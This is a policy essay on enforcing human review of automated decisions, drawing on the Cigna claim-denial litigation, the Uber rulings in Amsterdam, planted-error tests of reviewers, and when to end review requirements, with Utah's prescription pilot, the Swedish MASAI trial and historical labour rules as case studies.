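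At about 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials over two months would have taken its doctors about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many of these cases they had handled. A former Cigna doctor said that handling fifty cases took ten seconds.

Cigna disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information sent with the claim. According to *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial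 lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna has also said that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". PxDx seems much simpler than a modern AI system, but it raises the same question about the doctor's signature.

Cigna's account and the former employees' account could both be true. The former employees described doctors not opening the patient's file, but Cigna might still call a glance at two codes on a screen a review. A rule that names the documents a reviewer must consult would leave less room for this dispute.

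A reviewer who opens the file may still make a bad decision. One patient in ProPublica's report, himself a doctor, appealed Cigna's denial of a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor looked at his records and upheld the denial because they showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the patient took the test, an outside reviewer found it justified.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept that promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This is a useful precedent for anyone enforcing a rule that requires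 only that a person decide. But on a motion to dismiss, a judge generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and Drozd made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

He also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not shown which terms of their plans entitled them to the money. He let two claims proceed, one for breach of the duties federal law places on those who run employee benefit plans and the other under California's unfair-competition law.

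The case is still far from a verdict. In August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable proposed in August, the two sides would finish their written arguments on that request in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

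### The Amsterdam rulings

A Dutch court has gone further and found that human review was nominal. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. It largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the companies' algorithms (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts after software flagged them. Uber said that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Personnel Today. The lower court accepted that argument. The appeal court rejected it, finding on the facts that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court, 2023). That account is by Jacob Turner, a barrister who assisted the drivers. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated under the GDPR.

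According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's risk team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. Such evidence can be gathered without timing the reviewers. If an organisation's reviewers really do consider cases, it should be able to produce a few in which their work made a difference, and it can find them much more easily than a driver can. This is a good argument for making the organisation prove that its review is real.

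The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrecy to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, for failing to explain its decisions to two drivers from the UK and Portugal. This account comes from the drivers' own union, ADCU, in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

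In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €825 million, on Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, according to mind's *Pays-Bas : Uber condamné à une amende de plus de 800 millions d’euros*. Uber's systems could suspend drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, or permanently after repeated low ratings. The authority also faulted the information that Uber gave drivers, and based the fine on the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a vendor's blog post. Separately, the foundation WIE International has brought a collective action in the Netherlands on behalf of Uber drivers in seven countries over automated pay and ride allocation.

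### Planting known errors

In both cases, people suspected that something was wrong and took years to obtain the records. An inspector can get an answer sooner by slipping cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch.

Airports do this with threat image projection. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun or a knife into the X-ray image of a bag. If the screener reports it, she sees a message that it was a test. If she lets the bag through, the software records a miss. Managers can then measure how well she detects weapons even though she may never see a real one. Anthropic used the same idea in its experiment with dangerous commands, and testers refused only 13.6% of them.

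For the insurer, an inspector could take old claims that experts have already decided, change the names and dates, attach a wrong AI output, and mix them in with the reviewers' ordinary claims. Somebody has to remove each planted claim before the insurer pays it or sends a letter. The inspector should also choose the claims himself and keep the timing secret, or managers could warn the reviewers.

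#### How many errors to plant

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors. Their true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because another 100 errors would have given a slightly different count. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*),

where *s* is the share caught and *n* the number planted. With *s* = 0.30 and *n* = 100, the interval is 0.30 ± 0.09, or roughly 21% to 39%. Planting 1,000 errors would narrow it to about 27% to 33%.

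A hundred errors are too few to compare teams with similar catch rates. If one team catches 30 of 100 and another catches 40, the difference could easily be luck, so if a regulator published rankings on this basis, they would mostly reflect chance.

The inspector needs far fewer test errors to detect purely nominal review. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors has about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of missing ten in a row, and less than a one in a thousand chance (0.7^20) of missing twenty. If a reviewer misses all twenty, the inspector can be fairly sure that she catches fewer than 30% of errors, and can then check the access logs to find out why. He should not punish anyone for missing ten, because about 3% of reviewers who catch 30% of errors would do so by bad luck.

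The inspector also has to measure how often reviewers override correct outputs, because a reviewer who overrode everything would get full marks on a test containing only planted errors. Correct outputs are plentiful, so the inspector can use a large sample. If the insurer's reviewers override 40 of 1,000 correct outputs, the rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8% to 5.2%.

With both rates he can apply the break-even rule. The figures most favourable to the reviewers are the top of the first interval, 39%, and the bottom of the second, 2.8%. With those figures, review would raise accuracy only if the AI system were right on less than about 93% of claims (0.39/0.418), and the insurer's system is right on 94%. So if the planted errors resemble the real ones, the test can show that review lowers accuracy here, even though neither rate is known precisely.

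Invented errors planted to test reviewers are often cruder than real ones, and reviewers may learn to recognise them, for instance because the claimant has no earlier history with the insurer. Planting many errors can also make reviewers more alert than they would be if they almost never found one. An inspector can reduce these problems by reusing errors the system has made and planting them at a low rate over several months. Even then, a good score is less reliable than a bad one, because planted errors may still be easier to catch than real ones.

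### How large the penalty has to be

Nominal review saves the insurer €59,000 a month, or €708,000 a year. If its managers care only about money, they will review properly when the expected penalty is larger than the saving, which means that

penalty > yearly saving ÷ yearly chance of detection.

The penalty must exceed €14.16 million if the chance of detection is 5% a year, but only about €1.42 million if it is 50%. The larger penalty is about twenty times what the insurer would spend on careful review in a year, and a court might well call it disproportionate. But the insurer decides 120,000 claims a year, so the penalty works out to €118 per unread claim.

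Making the insurer hand back what it saved sounds like a fairer alternative, and it would nearly work if there were no limit on how far back the recovery could go. At a 5% chance of detection each year, the insurer would on average go undetected for twenty years and save €14.16 million. Taking all of it back would leave the insurer no better off, apart from interest. In practice, time limits prevent full recovery. California's unfair-competition law, for example, has a four-year limit, and four years of savings come to €2.83 million, a fifth of the penalty required.

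The sum also leaves out the 196 errors a month that careful review adds and nominal review avoids. If these errors cost the insurer money, it saves more than €708,000 by skipping careful review. As the AI system improves, nominal review may avoid even more errors, and a penalty that was just large enough would then be too small.

Managers do not calculate this exactly. Many obey the law because it is the law, others fear a scandal more than a fine, and some underestimate their chances of being caught. The calculation is most useful for showing how much a regulator gains by inspecting more often. A test with twenty planted errors would almost always expose purely nominal review, so a regulator that tested half of all insurers each year would have roughly a 50% chance of detecting it at any given insurer. It could then set fines at a tenth of the level it would need with a 5% chance.

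Once a court knows about a breach, detection is no longer a problem, so daily penalties can be modest. The €4,000 a day in the Uber case comes to €1.46 million a year, about twice what the hypothetical insurer saves. That is a small amount for a company of Uber's size, which is why the GDPR ties its maximum fines to worldwide turnover.

### Choosing a sanction

A fine can penalize the failure to review, whether or not anybody was harmed. Liability for wrong decisions would instead give the insurer a reason to avoid careful review. If it had to compensate someone for every error, it would pay for 600 errors a month under nominal review and 796 under careful review. Liability favors whichever arrangement makes the fewest errors, which suits a rule meant to improve accuracy but undermines one meant to give people a human answer. A legislature that wants the human answer would do better to set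 a fixed sum for each person who was promised a review and didn't get one.

Private lawsuits can enforce either kind of duty. They also produce evidence that a regulator might never ask for, such as the millions of pages in the Cigna case. But the people affected seldom know what happened to their claims. Judge Drozd removed three of the six patients from the case because Cigna presented evidence that PxDx had not denied their claims, and they had none to the contrary. He also dismissed another patient's unfair-competition claim because it was filed too late. The patient said he had learned of PxDx from the 2023 article, but a 2016 denial letter had mentioned it by name, without explanation. A notice that described what the reviewer had done would at least let people know they might have a case.

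Class actions help because few people would sue alone over a $350 test, but they are slow. In the Cigna case, the request to certify a class came more than three years after the first complaint and about four and a half years after the denials that ProPublica described.

Withdrawing a licence is a regulator's most powerful sanction and the hardest to use. Closing a large insurer would hurt its customers, so managers may reasonably doubt that the regulator would do it. Suspending the insurer's permission to use AI for one type of claim is a more believable threat. But if the AI system is better than the staff, claimants will get more wrong decisions during the suspension, so it should end as soon as the reviewers pass a new test.

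A staffing ratio limits how many cases each reviewer may handle. Inspectors can check it easily, and it reduces the incentive for nominal review. If the insurer must pay for 1,667 hours of reviewers' time each month, it saves no wages by giving them ten seconds per claim, unless it secretly assigns them other work. A ratio cannot ensure that reviewers read the files, and it needs regular revision as the mix of cases changes. It also makes compliance more expensive for an insurer with simple claims. Even so, it seems the best starting point for a regulator with few inspectors.

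Subsidies remove the financial motive to skip human review, since the state pays for it. They make most sense where society as a whole benefits, as with keeping skills in reserve. But an organisation can collect a subsidy for nominal review as easily as it can claim to comply with a law, so payment should depend on planted tests. Taxpayers may also object to paying an insurer €6 a claim for human review that makes its decisions less accurate.

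### Ways around the rule

An organisation can avoid a review requirement by splitting a decision into steps that the rule does not cover. Suppose a law requires human review before an insurer refuses a claim. The insurer's software could ask the claimant for another document, give her ten days to send it and then close the file as incomplete. She would go unpaid without a formal refusal, so no human would have to review her case. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in the SCHUFA case by treating a credit score as a decision when the lender draws strongly on it. Drafters can go further and cover any series of steps that has the same effect on the person as a refusal. Inspectors should then count closed and abandoned files along with refusals.

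Moving the work abroad is harder to judge. A reviewer in another country may do the job well, but the inspector can't visit her, see her workload or protect her if she complains. The remedy is to place the duty on whichever company makes decisions about people in the inspector's country, require it to keep the review logs there, and treat missing logs as missing reviews. A multinational company can also be sued in one country over its treatment of workers in another. The drivers in the October 2023 ruling worked in the UK and Portugal, but they could sue in Amsterdam, where Uber has a European company.

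The organisation can also blame the reviewer by citing a policy that tells staff to examine every case carefully and saying that she ignored it. This is another example of the moral crumple zone, and the best evidence against this defence is usually the organisation's own paperwork. A company that sends its reviewers monthly scorecards of the cases they have cleared will struggle to argue that it did not know how quickly they worked. A rule could state that a reviewer who keeps to her employer's targets is not at fault for the speed of her reviews.

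Reviewers are also the people most likely to reveal that review is happening in name only, and they need protection to do so. Two of the former Cigna doctors who spoke to ProPublica would not give their names because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements. A law could prevent companies from enforcing such agreements against people who report to a regulator. It would cost the public very little and would probably raise the chance of detection more than an extra inspector.

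### Liability for those who design and deploy the system

Protecting the reviewer from liability leaves the question of who should pay instead. In *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), the law professor Charlotte Tschider argues that the people responsible are mostly those who choose the data, design the decision process, and train, test and maintain the system, but never see the individual case. People harmed by an AI product have trouble recovering damages from them under American negligence and product liability law, because contracts limit the developer's liability and the origin of a fault is difficult to trace. Tschider proposes a regulatory scheme that would move liability from the human in the loop to the humans outside it.

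Making the reviewer pay for an error does little to prevent the next one, because she cannot change the training data or her own caseload. It is harder to divide liability between the developer and the organisation that uses the system. The developer can test for faults and describe the system's limits honestly, but it does not decide how much time reviewers get for each case. It seems right to hold the developer liable for defects and misleading documentation, and the organisation for staffing, targets and the authority it gives reviewers. The reviewer should be liable only for deliberate or reckless misconduct, such as approving claims for a bribe.

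The law would also have to stop the stronger party from shifting its share of the liability by contract. Otherwise, a large developer could require every small clinic that buys its software to bear all the losses. But heavier liability may discourage small developers and raise prices, and it could keep a system out of use even if it makes fewer errors than people do. Comparing the system's errors with those of the staff it replaced would reduce this risk, though it would not help a patient injured by an error the staff would not have made.

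Liability of this kind supports a human-in-the-loop requirement only indirectly. It gives victims someone to sue and designers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't require a person to see any decision. If the rule is meant to make someone answer for the result, liability may achieve that better than human review would.

### Whether strict enforcement causes more errors

A reviewer who knows that an inspector will study her approvals may override outputs she would otherwise have accepted, because overriding looks like effort and she doesn't want to be accused of nominal review. These overrides would add to the mistaken ones that people already make through overconfidence and double counting. Strict enforcement could therefore harm the claimants the rule is meant to protect.

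Better enforcement can prevent part of this harm. Inspectors should never treat a low override rate as a breach in itself, and should count mistaken overrides as carefully as missed errors. Penalties should fall on the organisation, so that reviewers gain nothing by looking busy. Reviewers should also have a way to show their work when they agree with the system. A sentence such as "the surgeon's report confirms that the operation was cosmetic" is better evidence of review than an unnecessary override.

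The rest of the harm comes from the requirement itself. Even if inspectors do everything right, moving the insurer from nominal to careful review raises its wrong decisions from 600 to 796 a month, an increase of 2,352 a year. The objection is correct in this example, and no method of inspection would change that. If the AI system were right on only 80% of claims, the same enforcement would prevent 280 errors a month.

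While the requirement is in force, a regulator should not overlook nominal review, even though doing so would give claimants more accurate decisions. Claimants would also get letters saying that a person had considered their claims when nobody had. Insurers that reviewed properly would be at a disadvantage to those that did not, and the reviewers would still be there to take the blame. If a legislature prefers 600 errors to 796, it should narrow or repeal the requirement, because leaving it unenforced reduces errors only at insurers willing to break the law.

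## Deciding when to relax or end the requirement

A legislature that may want to end a requirement should plan for that when it writes the rule. It should state which finding would end the requirement, set dates to check for it, withdraw human reviewers in stages, and keep a way to bring them back.

Like the task objective, that finding should be fixed before anyone knows the results, and "when review no longer helps" is too vague. A test with too few cases can miss a benefit, so an organisation could run a small test, find no clear difference and dismiss its reviewers. The rule should instead set a margin, the largest increase in errors the legislature would accept, and end the requirement only when a test has ruled out a larger increase. A drafter might write: "The duty to review a class of decisions ends when two yearly tests on randomly chosen cases have ruled out more than one extra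 serious error per 10,000 decisions without review." That margin is demanding, because even if no serious error occurred, each test would need about 30,000 cases by the rule of thumb for rare failures.

The rule should also say what happens if nobody acts by the review date. Under a sunset clause, the requirement lapses unless the legislature renews it, which suits a rule of doubtful benefit. A safeguard against disasters should not lapse because the legislature lacked time to renew it, so it is safer to keep it in force while a regulator publishes a review.

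An organisation that withdraws people from a process in stages may stop at a middle stage for good, with some people still involved. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed eighteen senior software practitioners and concluded that more autonomy was not always better and that the authority an organisation gives AI should match the checks it has in place.

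Restoring human review requires people who can still do the work, so an organisation should keep a few reviewers practising after the others leave. The regulator also needs the power to reinstate the requirement without waiting for a new law.

### A different ending test for each reason

| Reason for the person | Finding that should relax or end the rule | Finding that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting ordinary errors | Review no longer reduces the total harm from errors | The AI system does well on unusually easy cases |
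| Catching rare failures | Access limits or independent checks stop planted failures at least as well as people do | A few years without a disaster |
| Giving people a human answer | Almost nobody chooses a human decision when offered one | The AI system is more accurate |
| Keeping skills in reserve | A tested backup works without skilled staff | The AI system is more accurate |
| Paid work | The workers have retired or found comparable work | The AI system is cheaper or more accurate |
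| Influence over institutions | People have other, tested ways to refuse or change decisions | The AI system is more accurate |

Better software can remove the reason for a rule meant to catch errors, but it only changes how much is lost by keeping a rule meant to preserve people's work or influence. The legislature may still repeal the second kind of rule because the loss has become too great, but it should give that reason and not claim that the original purpose has disappeared.

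Rules meant to preserve citizens' influence over the state are the hardest to set end conditions for, because no test can measure whether the government would still respond to citizens if the rules were removed. At each review date, a legislature could at least check whether the officials whose roles the rule protects have ever refused anything.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The software may renew only existing prescriptions from a licensed professional, and only for about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every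 renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software issues the renewals and physicians check all of them afterwards. After that, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month.

The middle phase is a good idea because it shows how the AI system performs when it doesn't have to wait for a physician, while physicians still look for every error. The weakness is that the phases depend on the number of patients, not on the results. The agreement lists several measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI system, but sets no pass mark for them. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, but it hasn't said what result would lead it to do so.

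Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. This way of counting favors the AI system, since a second opinion could raise its score but never lower it. When the AI system declined to renew and passed the case on, physicians called 31% of its decisions overly cautious.

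These physicians worked with Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Their agreement with the AI system is also a weak test for ending the requirement. It counts against the system when the system notices a dangerous drug interaction that the physician misses, and in the system's favour when both miss it. A better test would compare the patients' health over time with that of similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures belong to later phases.

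With so few patients, rare harm could be missed. If none of the first 250 suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If none of the next 1,000 does either, it could still be about 0.24%. The monthly samples will detect a common fault quickly but may take a long time to find a rare one. If the AI system issued one dangerous renewal a month, a 5% sample would take 20 months on average to include one.

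Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, so the version that eventually runs alone may differ from the one physicians checked. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of this "scope creep", in which vendors change a product after its adoption with less scrutiny than it first received. A significant change should send a system back to an earlier phase. Utah says it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

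The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. The American College of Physicians objects to any plan to let AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, because a routine request can reveal that a patient is getting worse.

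In May the state answered that ordinary renewals often get little attention either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinicians who work through queues of requests with limited review of each patient, and pharmacists who may extend a prescription in an emergency using only the record of past sales. This is the right comparison because the AI system would replace actual practice, not an ideal doctor. But the state also accepts that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that a full medical record matters most for the long-term illnesses the pilot covers.

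The same memorandum recommended dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to see a physician after about 90 days and twice a year after that. The state proposed more human involvement for the riskiest drugs while still planning to reduce it for the rest. Other drafters should also vary the requirement by type of case, since an AI system is seldom ready to handle every type alone at once.

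Utah has changed the design for newer pilots. Two companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A third, Nolla Health, whose software prescribes acne creams, moves from advance checks to weekly checks after 100 patients, then to monthly samples of at least 10% after another 400. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews, which partly addresses the complaint that companies were checking their own products.

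All these pilots are temporary exceptions to the law. Doctronic's agreement ran for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to a year. If the state does nothing, the exception ends and the requirement for a licensed prescriber applies again, so the company must justify continued automation.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI breast-screening trial, described earlier, removed fewer people than Utah plans to and measured the effect much better. The researchers had an AI system score each woman's images for risk from 1 to 10, rather than giving every woman's images to two radiologists. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI system therefore replaced the second reader for most women, but a radiologist still looked at every image.

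The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of these cancers were visible on the images, but the readers missed them. The measure is a good test for deciding whether to end the requirement because it depends on what happened to the women, not on whether the radiologists agreed with the AI system.

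*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it narrowly met that criterion.

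The result shows that removing most second readings probably did no harm larger than the chosen margin. It doesn't establish that AI support reduced interval cancers, as AusDoc's headline claims it did, because the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%. AI support had a clearer advantage in detection, finding 80.5% of cancers compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

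The choice of margin was a value judgement that a large cut in radiologists' work was worth the risk of a 20% increase on the standard rate of interval cancers, or about 350 more per million women.

A test of this kind takes years. The last women joined in December 2022, and the final results appeared in January 2026, when newer AI systems were already available. Hospitals will have to judge whether the result applies to those systems. Removing the remaining radiologist, even just for women with the lowest scores, would need a separate trial.

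### Driverless cars and lorries

California lets companies remove the human driver in stages, through a series of permits. A company first gets a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test its cars with a safety driver, then one to test them without a driver, and finally one to offer them to the public. A separate state commission licenses paid rides. During driverless tests, a remote operator must have a communication link to the car, so a person is still involved at that stage.

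The permits also let the state reverse a stage quickly. On 2 October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers. The DMV didn't need a new law or a court ruling, but it depended on the company for an honest account of the accident. A system for reversing stages therefore needs to give the regulator independent access to the records.

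Heavy lorries have been more contentious. California long excluded self-driving vehicles above 10,000 pounds from its permits. In 2023 the legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a human safety operator in any such vehicle, and a DMV report on safety and employment before that requirement could end. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that the DMV already had the authority it needed, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would admit heavy lorries to the same series of permits as cars, but with far more test miles required.

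Unlike most such rules, AB 316 had a review date, but it had no clear test for when the requirement should end. The Teamsters union and its allies defended the bill as protecting both safety and jobs. If the DMV had reported that driverless lorries were safer but would put thousands of drivers out of work, the safety finding would have supported ending the requirement and the job losses would have supported keeping it. The legislature could have written two rules, one that ended when the lorries met a safety standard and another that paid for drivers' retraining or protected those already in the job.

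### Firemen and train crews

On a steam locomotive, the fireman shovelled coal and looked after the boiler. Diesel locomotives eliminated that work, but in 1937 American railways agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most of them. The union argued mainly on grounds of safety, saying that a second man could watch the track and signals, deal with mechanical trouble and take over if the driver fell ill. It also wanted to protect its members' jobs.

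In 1959 the railways claimed that all their outdated work rules, including this one, cost about $500 million a year, but they were a party to the dispute and used the figure in their campaign. Two more neutral bodies, a Canadian royal commission in 1958 and an American presidential commission in 1962, concluded that diesel freight trains could run safely without firemen, since other crew members could keep watch.

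In 1963 Congress prevented a national strike by sending the dispute to compulsory arbitration. The arbitrators let the railways abolish about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard work, but protected long-serving firemen and gave many others severance pay or a different job. Their decision expired after two years and the dispute resumed. In 1972, 35 years after the railways had agreed to keep the job, a new agreement let it disappear from freight trains as firemen left or became drivers. The settlement lasted because it protected the existing firemen without requiring the railways to replace them.

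The same argument then arose over the rest of the crew. In July 2013 an oil train that a lone driver had parked for the night rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the disaster, but unions and safety campaigners now had a strong reason to demand one. The US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 and withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying that accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. A federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. In April 2024 the agency adopted a two-person rule, with exceptions and a procedure for railways to seek approval for smaller crews.

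In both 2019 and 2024, the accident statistics were too thin to show whether small crews were safe. The agency wanted proof in 2019 that small crews were dangerous, but in 2024 it wanted a railway to show that a smaller crew would be safe. That change matters because, with so little evidence available, whichever side has to provide it usually loses.

### Petrol attendants

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon in 1951. Both states cited fire risk as a main reason, since customers might smoke or spill fuel. Established station owners in New Jersey also had a reason to support the ban, because a self-service station had begun to undercut their prices. Oregon's law eventually listed 17 justifications, including slippery surfaces and the needs of elderly and disabled drivers.

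The economists Johnson and Romeo estimated in 2000 that the bans raised petrol prices by roughly 3 to 5 cents a gallon. In return, drivers could stay in the car. The safety argument became much weaker as drivers in the other 48 states filled their own tanks for decades without frequent fires. If either law had been written to expire once other states' experience showed self-service to be safe, it would have ended long ago.

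New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol has lasted because customers like the service, even though the original reason for the ban no longer applies. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73% of residents said they preferred to have someone else pump their petrol. By then, many station owners wanted the ban to end because they could not find enough staff.

Oregon relaxed its ban on self-service gasoline in stages, allowing it in rural counties at night from 2016, at all hours there from 2018, and across the state from 2023. In the more populous counties, stations must still staff at least half of their pumps, so drivers can choose to have an attendant. Because these stations must charge the same price at every pump, drivers who serve themselves help pay the attendants' wages.

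### Ending too early and ending too late

Officials, like managers who hesitate to dismiss reviewers, have more reason to fear a disaster after they end a rule than the less visible errors the rule causes. They are therefore likely to keep the rule too long unless somebody measures the harm it does.

A simple calculation can put the two errors on the same scale. Let *q* be the probability that review still helps. If it does, removing it causes *E* extra serious errors a month for the *s* months until reviewers return. If review does harm, keeping it causes *L* extra serious errors a month for the *r* months until the next chance to end the rule. Removal is expected to do less harm if

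*qEs* < (1 − *q*)*Lr*.

Suppose a hospital would make five extra errors a month if it wrongly removed its reviewers and two a month if it wrongly kept them, and the next review date is three years away. If it could notice a wrongful removal and bring reviewers back within three months, that mistake would cause 15 errors, while wrongly keeping them until the review date would cause 72. Removal would then be the better choice unless the hospital were more than about 83% sure that review helped. If the reviewers had left and training new ones took four years, wrongful removal would cause 240 errors, and the threshold would fall to about 23%. These figures are invented, but they show that being able to bring reviewers back quickly can matter more than gathering more evidence about accuracy.

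An organisation that wants to remove the reviewer from an error-catching role should first have to prove that the AI system does better alone, because it has the data, can run the test and would save money. Once a fair test shows this, the burden of proof should pass to whoever wants to keep the reviewer. Otherwise, opponents of automation could keep asking for more studies while patients continued to receive worse decisions.

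For rare and irreversible disasters, the organisation should carry the burden of proof for longer, because years without an accident prove so little. It can also meet that burden by showing that the system has no means of causing the disaster. For rules that protect work or influence, the defenders should show at each review date that the rule still does so, and state what expense or harm it causes and who bears it. New Jersey's drivers could probably make that case, since they pay a few cents for a service most of them want. A hospital would find it much harder if its rule led to missed diagnoses.

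### When the machine has better judgement too

Diesel locomotives eliminated the fireman's manual work but could not watch for a child on the track, so the union could still argue that his judgement was needed. Self-service pumps replaced the attendant with the customer, who could also see a spill and stop. In both cases a person was still present. If an AI system judges better than its human reviewer, there is no longer a case for keeping her just to watch, unless she sees something the system does not.

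The precedents therefore provide little evidence about how safe it is to remove the last person with any judgement. They are also a poor guide to the harm of keeping one, because an idle fireman added to the railway's wage bill but seldom made the train less safe, whereas a reviewer can also make the results worse. That is a reason to end requirements for human error-checking sooner than the railways ended their fireman rules.

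They are more useful as a guide to politics. Supporters of a rule tend to find new reasons for it when the first one fails, and the people who would lose their jobs won't accept its end without a settlement. A fireman could train as a driver, but if AI systems outperform people at most kinds of judgement, reviewers may have no similar job to move into. A settlement that cut posts only as people retired would protect current reviewers but not those who might have succeeded them.

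Outsiders will also find it harder to tell when a rule has served its purpose. The arbitrators in 1963 could understand what a fireman did on a diesel and judge whether the train needed him. A regulator may be unable to tell which of two diagnoses is right without help from an AI system, perhaps one made by the company that wants to remove its human reviewers. Tests based on later events, such as the interval cancers in Sweden, rely less on AI, so regulators should start collecting data on those outcomes while people are still in the process.
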